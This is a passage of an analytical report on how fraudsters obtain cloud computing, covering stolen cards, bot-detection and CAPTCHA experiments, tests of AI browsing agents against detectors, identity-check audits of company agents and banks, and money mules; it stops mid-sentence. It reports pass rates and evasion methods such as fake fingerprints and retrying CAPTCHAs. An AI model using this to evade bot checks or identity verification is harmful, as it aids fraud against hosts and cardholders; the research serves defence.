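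The delivery address doesn't always lead to the criminal. UK Finance describes criminals who advertise discounted goods on social media, take a shopper's money, and then order the item from a real shop with a stolen card. The parcel goes to the shopper, who may not know anything is wrong. But this works only for goods that ordinary people want, and the criminal has to find a buyer for each fraudulent order.

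A host that sells computing typically starts a server within minutes of the payment's approval and needs no delivery address. The customer uses the processor time immediately, so the host can't recover it as it might recover a laptop. The thief doesn't need to find a buyer either, since they may want the computing itself. A host could hold every new customer's order for a day for review, but honest customers choose rented servers largely because they don't have to wait.

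A shop has lost the goods once the parcel arrives, but a host loses money by the hour and can stop the loss by turning the machine off. Chargebacks arrive far too late to prompt the host to do so. If a machine costs $10 an hour and the cardholder complains after 30 days, the thief has already had $7,200 of computing. The host therefore has to rely on quotas and on monitoring the account.

How much fraud a host tolerates also depends on how busy it is. Running an otherwise idle server costs little more than leaving it empty, so *L* is small and a doubtful customer is worth the risk. When GPUs are scarce, each fraudulent customer displaces a paying one and *L* approaches the full price. Commercial incentives alone should therefore make hosts strictest about their most sought-after hardware and more relaxed about the cheap servers that are enough for sending spam or running a program that calls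 an AI model elsewhere.

### Insiders at payment firms

The payment sequence relies on the merchant being an honest business and on the acquirer having checked this. A German-led investigation suggests how much fraud is possible when both assumptions fail. In November 2025, German authorities and Europol, the EU's police agency, announced 18 arrests over a scheme that had allegedly charged stolen cards for fake subscriptions to dating, pornography and streaming sites between 2016 and 2021. Investigators estimated that the scheme involved more than 19 million subscriptions, affected 4.3 million cardholders in 193 countries, and caused more than €300 million in damage.

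The sites allegedly existed only to generate charges. The suspects kept the charges small, at around €50 a month, and described them vaguely so that many cardholders would overlook them. Based on the published totals, the damage averaged about €70 per cardholder. The merchants were shell companies. Investigators accused executives and compliance staff at German payment firms of giving the networks access to the card system in return for fees.

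These are allegations, and they concern criminals who wanted to receive card payments, which is harder to arrange than making them. Someone who only wants to rent a server with a stolen card does not need a corrupt acquirer. The case is still relevant to how far card networks can serve as a chokepoint, because the networks depend on payment firms to vet merchants, and those firms earn fees on every payment a merchant processes. If the accusations are right, the scheme ran for about five years, and each small charge that a cardholder failed to notice in that time would have been counted in the official statistics as an honest payment.

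## Experiments on detecting automated visitors

Opening accounts in bulk takes software, so a host that could reliably tell programs from people could stop most bulk sign-ups, even if each one used a new card and IP address. Researchers can test this check better than most other checks because they can send bots to a website and count both the failures and the successes. Their experiments give pass rates, which seized records and case reports almost never contain.

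### What a website can observe

Many websites buy bot detection from a specialist company. The website adds the company's script to its pages to collect data about each visitor's browser and actions. The company turns the data into a risk score or a verdict, and the website then admits the visitor, sets a puzzle, slows the visitor down or refuses access. *Web Runner 2049* (Amin Azad, Starov and colleagues, 2020), a study of 15 such services, found that some let each website choose how high a score to tolerate, so the same detector can be stricter on one site than on another.

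The IP address is the easiest evidence to collect, since it comes with every request. An address in a data centre probably belongs to a server, and few people browse the web from a server. An address with a history of abuse is more likely to be used for abuse again. Judging visitors this way wrongly flags honest people who use a VPN or share an address with someone who misbehaved. It also misses bots that use residential proxies, which Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues say in *BADPASS* give malicious actors the advantage.

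*Device fingerprinting* means recognising a visitor by the technical traits of the browser and machine. A script reads dozens of these traits, such as screen size, fonts, memory, processor cores, language and time zone. It may also have the browser draw a hidden picture, which varies slightly with the graphics hardware. Few people share the whole combination of traits, even though many share each one. A host can use the combination to detect that forty new customers are all using one laptop, or to spot the traces that automation software leaves in a browser.

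Detection services sometimes flag real people because their browsers are unusual. *FP-Inconsistent* (Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested two privacy browsers on the detection service DataDome. It flagged 41% of the requests from Brave, which alters some browser traits to prevent tracking, and every request from Tor, which also hides the user's address. A competing service, BotD, flagged no requests from either browser. Neither result is very good, since a service that never flags Tor will also admit bots that use it.

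Detectors also analyse behaviour. People move the mouse in curves, type unevenly and pause to read, while a simple bot fills in a form instantly. But a password manager also fills in forms instantly, and someone who navigates by keyboard because of a disability may not move the mouse at all.

If the other evidence is doubtful, the website can present a *CAPTCHA*, a task meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. This gives a wrongly suspected person a way to continue, though with some delay and annoyance.

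### Commercial detectors before 2025

Amin Azad and colleagues tested the services on the websites of paying customers, usually ten per service. In one experiment, they registered their own accounts and then had bots try to log in with the correct password from a different place and device, as a criminal who had bought stolen passwords would. The most successful bot got in 82.5% of the time, and the least successful got in 40% to 60% of the time.

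In another experiment, bots tried to copy 1,000 pages from each site. More than 75% of the protected sites stopped the crudest bots. Bots that used real browsers that are rarely automated got past the protection at roughly the same share of sites. The protection services had apparently learned to recognise popular automation tools but had little information for recognising rare ones.

Only four of ten services became much stricter when the researchers changed their bots' IP addresses by moving them from a university network to a rented cloud server.

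One service did very well at stopping password guessing with hardly any bot detection. It cut off every bot after five login attempts, whatever the bot looked like. Many sites using the other services set no such limit, and a bot could make 1,000 guesses. Like a quota on a free account, a limit on attempts works because the website doesn't have to know who is a bot.

These tests date from the late 2010s, and the researchers built the bots themselves, so professional operators might have done better. Venugopalan and colleagues instead bought traffic from 20 sellers who advertised it as realistic. They gave each seller a different secret address on a test website, so any request to that address had to come from that seller's bots. The site received 507,080 requests between September and November 2023. DataDome, which advertised 99% accuracy, missed 44.56% of them, and BotD, which advertised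 99.5%, missed 52.93% (the paper's abstract swaps the two miss rates).

Results varied widely between sellers. DataDome missed under 3% of one seller's requests and 97% of another's. Two sellers got more than 80% of their requests past both services. A buyer who can try several sellers and keep the best will therefore have a much higher pass rate than the average.

On the other hand, these bots only had to load a page, because the sellers' customers wanted fake page views to earn advertising money. A bot that opens an account has to fill in forms and perhaps solve a CAPTCHA, and each step gives the detector more evidence. The 45% to 53% range is therefore probably too high an estimate of *p* for sign-ups.

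### Invented and stolen fingerprints

An *anti-detect browser* is supposed to defeat fingerprinting by reporting false traits, so that one person with one computer looks like many people with many computers. This is difficult because the traits have to be consistent with each other. A browser that reports running on a phone must also report a phone's screen, processor and touch controls, and its time zone should match the location of its IP address.

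Venugopalan and colleagues found that bots with altered fingerprints often reported inconsistent details. Real iPhones came in 12 screen sizes at the time, but the supposed iPhones in the purchased traffic had 83. One seller promised visitors from Europe, and 99.83% of its requests came from addresses in European time zones, but only 56% of the browsers had their clocks set to such a time zone. Some requests carrying the same cookie, and so presumably from the same machine, reported many different types of processor.

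The researchers turned these contradictions into rules. For each pair of related traits, they counted how many values of one trait occurred with each value of the other. They took a suspiciously large number, such as 83 screen sizes for one phone, as a sign of combinations that no real device has. With the rules added, DataDome's detection rate rose from 55% to 77% and BotD's from 47% to 71%, so the share of bots that got through fell by nearly half. If everything else stayed the same, the cost of each successful visit would almost double.

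The rules also flagged about 3% of 2,206 requests from students, probably because some students were experimenting with false browser names. At that rate, a website with a million honest visits a day would get about 30,000 false alarms, too many to block outright. The study suggests showing flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead.

How long such rules will keep working is uncertain. The bots in the test weren't designed to evade them, because the rules didn't exist yet, and a developer who learns that a certain combination of traits is impossible can stop using it. Venugopalan and colleagues expect bots to keep making mistakes because so many traits have to be consistent. That is plausible for invented fingerprints, but a criminal can also copy a real person's fingerprint.

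Campobasso and Allodi (2020), in *Impersonation-as-a-Service*, studied an invitation-only Russian market that sold profiles of malware victims. Each profile combined passwords, cookies and browser details that the malware had collected from the victim's computer. The market also supplied software that loaded a purchased profile into the buyer's browser. This was meant to get past *risk-based authentication*, in which a website compares each login with the account's history and asks for a second proof of identity only if something looks different.

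The market listed about 262,000 profiles at an average price of $7.83. In a sample of 13,512 profiles, the average price was $8.84 for 31 sets of stolen data, or about 28 cents a set, and most of the sets came from different websites. The average stolen card in the leaked shop records cost more, at roughly $13. A hijacked account may also come with a payment method and a good history.

Campobasso and Allodi bought no profiles, for ethical reasons, so the study has no figures on how often a profile worked. Fingerprints taken directly from the victim's device were rare, averaging 0.06 per profile. The market's software generated the other fingerprints from whatever the malware had collected, and some may have contained the same kinds of contradiction as an invented fingerprint. The profiles probably still helped attackers. Earlier research cited in the paper found that attacks using browser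 details from phishing victims were 40 times as likely to succeed as attacks using leaked passwords alone.

Police closed Genesis Market, a large market of this type, on 4 April 2023. According to eucrim's *Genesis Market Taken Down*, it sold fingerprints, cookies and saved logins along with the means to use them, and had listed data from more than two million people. The Justice Department's *Genesis Market Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports over 1.5 million compromised computers. The two figures are compatible because several people can share a computer. Eurojust's *Online market selling stolen account credentials to criminals worldwide taken down* (2023) says buyers used the stolen credentials for fraud.

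The operation involved 17 countries and targeted customers as well as the market. *Law enforcement just arrested 120 people in an international malware crackdown* (Tucker and Bajak, 2023) reported that officials seized 11 domain names and arrested about 120 users. So even a good disguise on the websites where buyers used the profiles did not keep all of them anonymous to the police.

### CAPTCHAs

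Programs could already solve most common CAPTCHAs before general-purpose AI agents became widespread. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) compared the results of 1,400 people solving 14,000 CAPTCHAs with those of the best published attacks.

| CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
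| Ticking a box (reCAPTCHA) | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Typing distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | Under 1 | 99.8% |
| Choosing images (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| Choosing images (hCaptcha) | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Sliding a puzzle piece (Geetest) | 28–30 | Unknown | 5.3 | 96% |

The comparison between people and programs is imperfect. The figures for programs come from separate papers, some of them years older, and the CAPTCHAs may have changed in between. The accuracy for distorted text measures how often people agreed with each other, and it rises to between 73% and 93% if capitalization is ignored. The 71–85% for ticking a box matches the share of participants who saw only the box and no image puzzle, so it may not be an accuracy rate. Even so, programs did so well that correcting these problems would hardly make CAPTCHAs look effective at excluding them.

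A bot operator can also get past CAPTCHAs without a program that solves them. Searles and colleagues describe businesses that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs for bots, and these workers can solve any puzzle that ordinary customers can. The CAPTCHA then adds a small charge to each attempt, which raises *c* a little and leaves *p* almost unchanged.

CAPTCHAs also put off honest customers. In a follow-up experiment, 174 of 574 paid participants gave up before finishing. Those who met the CAPTCHAs while creating accounts were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had agreed only to solve CAPTCHAs. The experiment asked for ten in a row, which is more than any website would, but real customers aren't paid to solve them. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 users of reCAPTCHA's second version, concluded that websites should stop using it.

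General-purpose AI agents did much worse than specialised solvers at first. In May 2025, the best agents scored far below human level on the interactive puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld*. A year later, Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight models on ten types of simulated CAPTCHA. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, answered correctly 90% of the time, compared with 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 70% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for the weakest model. Agents clearly got much better, but the two studies used different puzzles, so they don't measure the rate of improvement.

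Song and colleagues then made the test harder by also checking how the agent reached its answer, for instance whether it dragged a puzzle piece along a plausible path. On the eight types that allowed this, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88% to 24%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 45%. The agents often found the right answer but used the mouse in a way the checker rejected.

Puzzles that an agent passes 45% of the time are a weak barrier if the website allows retries. With three independent attempts, the agent would pass at least once 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since Gemini passed 90% of one type of puzzle and 13% of another, but a website that offers a different puzzle after each failure would help the agent. A real site would be harder to pass than the simulation, which left out the other evidence that a commercial detector uses. All eight models date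 from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

### AI agents in ordinary browsers

AI browsing agents are harder to recognise by IP address or software than older bots, because many run on the user's computer, in a normal browser, with a household IP address. *A Whole New World* (2025) argues that AI agents are still easy to fingerprint because they are much more uniform than people. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, tested this with seven agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Each agent performed about 1,000 tasks on a test website, where it booked flights, shopped and wrote forum posts. Fifty-six students did the same tasks.

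A classifier that used only fingerprints to sort visitors into humans and the seven agents did a mediocre job, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Three of the agents sometimes had identical fingerprints because they ran in similar browsers on the same computers. The students used their own computers, which made them easier to tell apart from the agents than if both had used the same machines.

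Detection using behaviour alone scored 0.999, and detection using both behaviour and fingerprints scored 1. The agents' mouse pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, and most agents pasted text or typed it far faster than a person could. The students were slower and much less regular.

The perfect score came from a test set with only about 109 sessions by students, and a detector that makes no mistakes in 109 sessions could still have a true error rate of nearly 3%. The classifier also did worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, although adding fingerprints brought it back above 0.93. None of the agents seemed to be trying to pass for human. The researchers expect the differences to shrink if developers start making agents imitate human behaviour, as software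 for older bots already does.

The researchers turned on the free bot controls of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for millions of websites. Six of the seven agents still completed their tasks, even though they weren't hiding. Cloudflare stopped only Manus, probably because Manus identified itself. Cloudflare's paid products might have caught more.

### Getting in and staying in

All these experiments end soon after the visitor gets in, so they measure the pass rate for one step but not the account's lifetime *T*. A host can keep collecting evidence for as long as the account exists. If the host notices that several new accounts share a device and closes them after one day instead of ten, each account-day costs ten times as much, but the pass rate in a laboratory test of the sign-up page would be the same.

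Some detectors deliberately delay their response. In the password-guessing tests, Amin Azad and colleagues found services that let a bot keep guessing but refused it even when it entered the correct password.

Campobasso and Allodi had 11 accounts on the criminal market and used a program to copy its listings. The market's operators banned two accounts while the program was running around the clock, and three more after the researchers had slowed it down. The program finished copying the listings only after the researchers made it browse more like a person. The operators' detection led to five bans and delayed the researchers a good deal, but it didn't keep them out.

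Bot detection elsewhere can be expected to make each account more expensive and sometimes shorter-lived. This adds up for an operation that needs thousands of accounts, but matters much less to someone who needs a few good ones. Charles Parks used five accounts at one cloud provider, a number anyone can open by hand. An AI agent with a human helper could do the same, and the website would correctly classify the person filling in the form as human.

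### Signed agents

Websites increasingly have reasons to admit some machines. A shop may welcome an agent that is buying something for a customer but want to block one that is copying its prices. To do this, the shop needs to know which machine is visiting, and *Web Bot Auth* is an emerging standard for identifying it. The agent's operator uses a secret key to add a cryptographic signature to the agent's requests, and the website checks the signature against the operator's published public key. Anybody can copy the name that a browser reports, but forging the signature would require the secret key.

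By spring 2026, several bot-detection companies supported Web Bot Auth, but agents had been slower to adopt it. Wang and colleagues list four of the seven agents they studied as not participating: OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. Participating operators can still choose which requests to sign.

Manus was the only agent that Cloudflare stopped, apparently because it identified itself honestly. Operators will have little reason to sign their agents until signing brings a benefit, such as access that unsigned agents don't have.

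A signature also identifies the agent's operator, not the person instructing the agent. If the operator knows its customers, a website with a complaint can ask it to find that person. But if the customer signed up under a false name or hijacked someone's account, the website can trace the agent only as far as the operator, even though the signature is genuine.

Web Bot Auth doesn't make unsigned visitors any easier to classify, because people don't sign their requests either. A website that rejected all unsigned traffic would lose nearly all its human customers. If it accepts unsigned traffic, an agent can leave out the signature and go through the same checks as everyone else. A missing signature would be suspicious only if people had some way to prove that they were people, and that would bring back the problem of checking identity.

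## Undercover tests of identity checks

Bot detection can show that a new customer is human, but identifying the customer requires a know-your-customer check. The best evidence on how firms carry out these checks comes from *audit studies*, in which researchers pose as customers and record what each firm asks for. The researchers make every attempt themselves, as in the experiments with bots, so they know how many failed.

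The largest audits tested banks that open company accounts and firms that set up companies. These businesses don't rent out servers, but a company can hold a bank account, sign contracts and be the named customer on a hosting account. CISA and its partners advise internet providers to ask new customers for company details. Those details lead to an accountable person only if the firm that set up the company found out who was buying it.

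### How the audits worked

A *shell company* has no real business of its own. Most have legal uses, such as holding property. According to *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, one costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up. The person who really controls a shell company is its *beneficial owner*. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering, requires governments to make sure the authorities can identify this person. Few company registries collect this information, so in practice identifying the owner falls to *company agents*, the firms that form and sell companies.

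The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent emails in their names to 3,773 company agents in 182 countries. Each email requested a company and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the agent would need. Agents generally received two emails, at least three months apart to make them less likely to notice the test.

Each agent got a randomly chosen version of the email. Some versions came from a low-risk customer. Others came from someone who worked in government procurement in a very corrupt country, someone who fitted the profile of a terrorist financier, or someone who offered extra money to skip the identity check. Random assignment spreads strict and lax agents evenly across the versions, so a large difference in the replies must come from the emails.

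An agent passed the test if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo identity document, and half passed if it would accept a plain scan. An agent that offered a company without asking for any document failed. The test covered only what agents said they would need, so some might have asked for a passport later, and others might have barely checked the one they received.

### What company agents asked for

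The team repeated the test in 2020–21 with more than 5,400 emails. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds. The percentages are shares of all emails sent and don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Offer, certified identity document required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
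| Offer, plain copy accepted | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offer, no identity document required | 8.7% | 10.0% |

In the first round, 616 of 7,146 emails, or about one in 12, led to an offer of an anonymous company. (The original report puts the total at 7,466 emails.) If each email has the same independent chance of getting an offer, sending eight makes at least one offer more likely than not, and sending fifty makes it almost certain.

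The same 616 offers were 22% of all replies and 30% of all offers. The researchers' headline figure, that 48% of replies failed to ask for proper identification, also includes agents who would accept a plain copy. Shares of replies help in judging how well agents follow the rules, but the share of all emails is a better measure of *p*, the pass rate. However, a sender loses almost nothing when an email goes unanswered.

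Agents in tax havens did much better at stopping anonymous customers than agents in rich countries. A customer would have needed more than 25 emails to get an anonymous company from an agent in a tax haven, compared with about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 12 in developing countries. In the United States, 78% of emails got no reply, probably because many agents serve only domestic customers. But 274 of the 336 American offers (82%) required no identification.

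Findley, Gullo and colleagues link the havens' good record to years of pressure from larger countries, which got the havens to tighten their laws but tightened their own less. The imbalance seems to have lasted, since GI ACE's *Fighting illicit financial flows* (2026) places the most consequential gaps in financial transparency in the United States and China.

Identity checks can work. *Global Shell Games* reports that in several countries that regulate agents, the agents asked for identification almost every time. But customers can buy a company in any country, so one country's strict checks mostly protect its own reputation unless lax countries tighten theirs.

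A country's laws are also a poor guide to what its agents do. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, compared the behaviour of 1,639 agents with FATF's official grades for countries. Grades on two of the three relevant rules explained almost none of the variation between agents, and grades on the third explained less than 4%. Findley, Gullo and colleagues found that their own index of financial regulation explained 17% of the variation between countries, but they left out countries where fewer than ten agents had replied.

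Rules became stricter in many countries between the two rounds, yet the share of emails that led to an anonymous company rose slightly. Among agents who made an offer, the share requiring no document rose from 30% to about 40%. But refusals also rose. The researchers put little weight on the change because they had searched for agents more thoroughly the second time, and some of the original firms had closed.

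Public registers of beneficial owners were a popular reform of that decade, but they usually relied on owners to declare themselves truthfully. The British register, for example, contained an obviously false entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

### Whether riskier customers had more trouble

FATF tells firms to check risky customers more carefully. In the first round, agents replied less often to customers who looked corrupt, but those who did reply were also less likely than usual to demand certified documents. Agents were more careful with possible terrorists and offered them fewer anonymous companies, but one agent told such a customer that forming the company anonymously would cost an extra $25.

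Reminding agents of the rules, or of the penalties for breaking them, made no difference overall, although in the study by Allred and colleagues, agents in tax havens reacted noticeably to mentions of international law. Offering agents more money to break the rules sharply reduced the share who demanded certified documents.

Publicity may have more effect than written rules. In a later experiment, the same researchers sent about 5,000 emails, half under the names of sanctioned Russian officials and the rest under low-risk names. UT Austin News' *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* (2023) reports that in 2020 someone using an official's name had about the same access as anyone else and needed an average of 14 enquiries for an anonymous company. By mid-2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, it took twice as many.

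The pass rate had halved, from about 7% to 3.6%, even though the officials had been under sanctions since 2012. That is a large drop, but it still means about one pass for every 28 emails, which one person could send in an afternoon. The officials were also among the most notorious customers in the world, and an unknown person with an ordinary name would attract much less attention.

### Banks

Regulators have fined several banks billions of dollars, so banks have far more to lose than company agents if they accept a criminal as a customer. To test whether this makes banks more careful, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (*Behavioral Institutionalism*, 2021) made 15,563 approaches to about 5,000 banks, three to each. They also asked about 7,000 company agents to arrange bank accounts.

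This time the researchers legally formed a dozen real companies and told the banks nothing false, because lying to a bank can be a crime. They signalled risk mainly through the country where a company was registered. Australia and New Zealand served as the low-risk comparison, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh suggested corruption, the British Virgin Islands and Seychelles suggested tax evasion, and Pakistan suggested terrorist financing. In some emails they also insisted on secrecy. The companies' stated turnover was $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

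Banks answered 22.7% of the emails. Most of the failures to reply were probably due to poor customer service rather than careful screening. Only about a quarter of the same banks had answered a harmless enquiry that the team sent beforehand, and when the researchers then telephoned 95 of the banks that had not replied, more than three quarters were unreachable.

Banks more often refused the Pakistani companies and the customers who asked for secrecy, while most other differences were small or absent. When banks reacted to risk, they tended to turn the customer away, and they did not ask the remaining risky customers for more proof. A customer's size made no measurable difference. The 116 scholars surveyed beforehand had expected banks to react to risk much more strongly.

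The researchers later softened their conclusion, though the wording changed more than the finding. In the 2021 draft, they called banks remarkably insensitive to risk. The abstract in *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman) describes banks as moderately responsive, with small effects. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies.

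The draft explains the banks' behaviour by *organisational scripts*, the standard procedures that large organisations develop so that staff don't have to judge each case individually. On this theory, small agents with few procedures should have reacted to risk more than banks did, but they reacted even less. Fear of punishment explains that difference better, because regulators rarely pursue agents and in some countries don't regulate them at all. Scripts still explain well why banks treated a $30 million customer like a $500,000 one, since a clerk following a checklist has no reason to look at turnover.

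Judging a company by its country is also easy to exploit, because a customer can buy a company registered in a country with a good reputation. New Zealand was part of the low-risk comparison in this experiment, but *Global Shell Games* describes a plane, leased by an anonymous New Zealand shell company, that police found in Bangkok in 2009 carrying North Korean weapons to Iran.

In about a third of the replies that requested identity documents, the documents did not have to be those of the company's owner. A passport from the employee or representative who wrote the email would apparently have been enough. A bank that accepts this may hold a genuine document and still not know who controls the account. The same problem arises when real people lend their accounts to criminals.

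### Forged documents and faces

The results of these audits give an idea of how much a convincing forged passport would help, although no audit tested whether firms could recognise one. In the first round of *Global Shell Games*, 8.7% of emails led to an offer that required no document, and another 10.2% led to an offer that required only a plain copy. Someone with a forged scan that always passed would therefore have succeeded with about 19% of emails, and needed five or six emails per company on average instead of twelve. The 19% is an upper limit because some agents would have spotted the forgery.

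Image generators have made such scans cheaper to produce. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, warned in November 2024 that banks were reporting more suspected use of AI-generated media, often in forged documents meant to get past their identity checks.

A firm can respond by asking for a live video of the customer's face and comparing it with the photo on the document. It can also read the chip in a modern passport, which carries a digital signature that a forger can't produce without the issuing country's secret key. Reading the chip confirms that the document data are genuine, but not that the right person is holding the passport. The face comparison is meant to confirm that, but it is of little use if the customer can replace the camera's picture with a synthetic one.

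Like Stripe's counts of blocked free trials, firms' counts of the forgeries they catch leave out the ones that get through. To measure the pass rate, someone has to submit a known number of forgeries, ideally with the firm's permission, and count how many the firm accepts.

### What verified accounts cost

Prices offer another way to measure a check without knowing how many attempts failed. A seller who makes accounts in bulk has to recover the cost of the failures from the accounts that work. If sellers compete, the price of an account should settle a little above

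**cost per successful account = c / p**

where *c* is the cost of an attempt. A stricter check should raise the price, whether it makes attempts more expensive or makes more of them fail.

Phone verification, in which a website sends a code by text message, had a visible effect on account prices. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) is a ten-month study of the trade in phone-verified Google accounts, based on 4,695 purchased accounts and a random sample of 300,000 more from Google. Slides from the same project, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues), put the price of phone-verified accounts at 10 to 100 times that of others. Unverified email accounts at two other providers sold for $5 to $8 per thousand, which implies a price of very roughly 5 to 80 cents for a verified account.

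That increase is large for someone who wants a million accounts but trivial for someone who wants ten. The sellers also kept their costs down, chiefly by getting numbers from free internet telephone services. A phone check adds no more to the cost of an account than the price of the cheapest number the website will accept.

The trade now covers far more than email. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes markets that openly sell text-message verifications, which they get from large banks of SIM cards. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index records the daily price of a verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025).

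The data covers both countries and platforms, which helps to explain price differences. If a number from the same country costs more for one platform than for another, the SIM card can't be the reason, so the more expensive platform must be stricter or more popular with buyers. If the price for one platform varies between countries, the reason is more likely to be the cost of phone numbers or the local rules on buying SIM cards. The index also records how many verifications are in stock, which can help to tell a shortage from a surge in demand.

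Even with these comparisons, a price leaves a lot open:

- It combines *c* and *p*, so a tenfold price could mean that attempts cost ten times as much or that only a tenth as many succeed.
- It doesn't include the account's lifetime *T*. An account that costs 50 cents and lasts a day is a worse buy than one that costs $3 and lasts a month.
- It measures the difficulty for a specialist who has the equipment. An amateur may find the check much harder, while someone who needs one account can use their own phone for free.
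- A check that defeats every seller produces no price at all, and so does one that nobody wants to pass.

Text-message verification is also only one of the steps a cloud provider may require. At these prices, passing it adds little to the price of a stolen card, which averaged about $13 in the leaked shop records.

### Which providers must check their customers

Banks must verify their customers in nearly every country, because more than 180 countries have committed to FATF's standards. Company agents are less consistently required to verify theirs, and the United States doesn't regulate them as FATF requires. In 2021 Congress passed a law that required most companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

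American cloud and hosting companies have no general duty to verify who their customers are. Sanctions law bars them from serving certain people, so they have a reason to check customers' names against the official lists, but a false name defeats that check.

The identification rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 stems from a presidential order of January 2021 and is still not in force. It would require American providers to check the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who train certain large AI models. Providers with an approved programme against abuse could avoid the identity checks. The reporting requirement relied on a second order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

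The European Union doesn't generally require cloud providers to identify their customers either, though it has imposed similar duties on related businesses. Its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires companies that register domain names to collect and verify their customers' details. The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to collect identity and payment details from traders. It mainly requires ordinary hosts to give people a way to report illegal content and to respond to those reports.

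India went further in 2022, when its cybersecurity agency ordered data centres, cloud companies and sellers of virtual servers to record their customers' validated names and addresses and keep them for at least five years. Russia also requires hosts to identify customers. If hosts behave like company agents, these laws will be a poor predictor of what identification customers actually have to show.

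### The missing audit of cloud companies

No one seems to have published an audit of cloud or hosting companies on the scale of *Global Shell Games*. The nearest equivalent is a test by Alrwais and colleagues, who made two reseller applications under a false name. Both succeeded, but this is weak evidence that providers usually accept such applications, because two out of two would succeed 9% of the time even if providers accepted only 30%.

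The audits of banks and agents are an uncertain substitute for tests of cloud providers. They tested how staff answer email, whereas software handles most cloud sign-ups. Software applies the same rule to every customer and can weigh dozens of risk signals at once, so a cloud provider may react to risk much more than the banks did. But it may also accept a well-prepared customer every time, whereas a clerk might occasionally become suspicious.

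Much of the checking happens after sign-up, so a proper audit would have to do more than ask which documents a provider wants. Researchers would need to open accounts, pay for them, request higher quotas and record how long each account lasted. They would need many separate identities, because a provider that linked the attempts would start refusing them all. False documents are illegal in many countries, so outsiders would struggle to do this lawfully, but a cloud company could commission the test on itself and publish the pass rate.

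## Bank and police records on money mules

Some of the banks in those audits would have accepted an employee's passport instead of one from the person who controlled the company. Criminals use the same gap when they move stolen money through the personal accounts of money mules, some of whom don't understand what they are part of. The bank has a customer with a real passport, but somebody else decides where the money goes.

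### Why stolen money is hard to keep

A thief with a stolen banking password can send money out within minutes, but the bank can see where it went and can often get it back. Florêncio and Herley (2012), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, explain why banks need this ability. American rules limit a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it promptly, and most banks refund everything. If untraceable, irreversible transfers were easy, any customer could send savings to a second account, report a theft and collect a refund. So a transfer that needs only a password has to be reversible. Banks require customers to appear in person, show identification and sign before making an irreversible payment such as a cashier's cheque.

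The paper lists five thefts from small organisations in which banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million stolen. The examples come from one journalist's blog, so they may not be typical.

A mule lets the thief turn a reversible payment into an irreversible one. In the paper's example, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who loses the $8,100 that the thief gained.

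Many mules can't repay that much, and then a bank bears the loss. Letting a customer wire out money that has just arrived is therefore a bit like making a loan, so the mule's bank has a stronger financial reason to be careful than a hosting company does.

### Where banks can step in

Britain has the best recent data, mostly on *authorised push payment fraud*, in which a criminal tricks the victim into making the transfer. The victim's bank can question or delay the payment before sending it. The mule's bank can act when the account opens, when the money arrives and when it leaves.

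At the first of these points, a bank can look for signs that someone other than the applicant will use the account. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, found in *Proceeds of fraud* (2023) that some firms had accepted several customers who all used the same device for no clear reason. A shared device often means the customers have sold their accounts to a *mule herder*, who now controls them. Some firms also didn't ask about income, so they had no stated income to compare with later deposits.

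Some firms also watched outgoing payments closely but not incoming ones, so they noticed mules late or not at all. The typical signs of a mule account are a large deposit into a new or dormant account, followed by payments out for similar amounts. According to the FCA's *Firms’ use of the National Fraud Database (NFD)* (2025), firms that caught mules promptly looked for such signs, including money that left within minutes and sudden cash withdrawals.

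A mule's bank can also warn the next bank in the chain. Most firms investigated alerts about accounts that received money directly from a victim, but they responded less to alerts about the second or third account in a chain.

### The scarce-mule argument

Florêncio and Herley's *Phishing and Money Mules* argued in 2010 that the supply of mules, not of stolen passwords, limited online bank fraud. Each theft needs both, so

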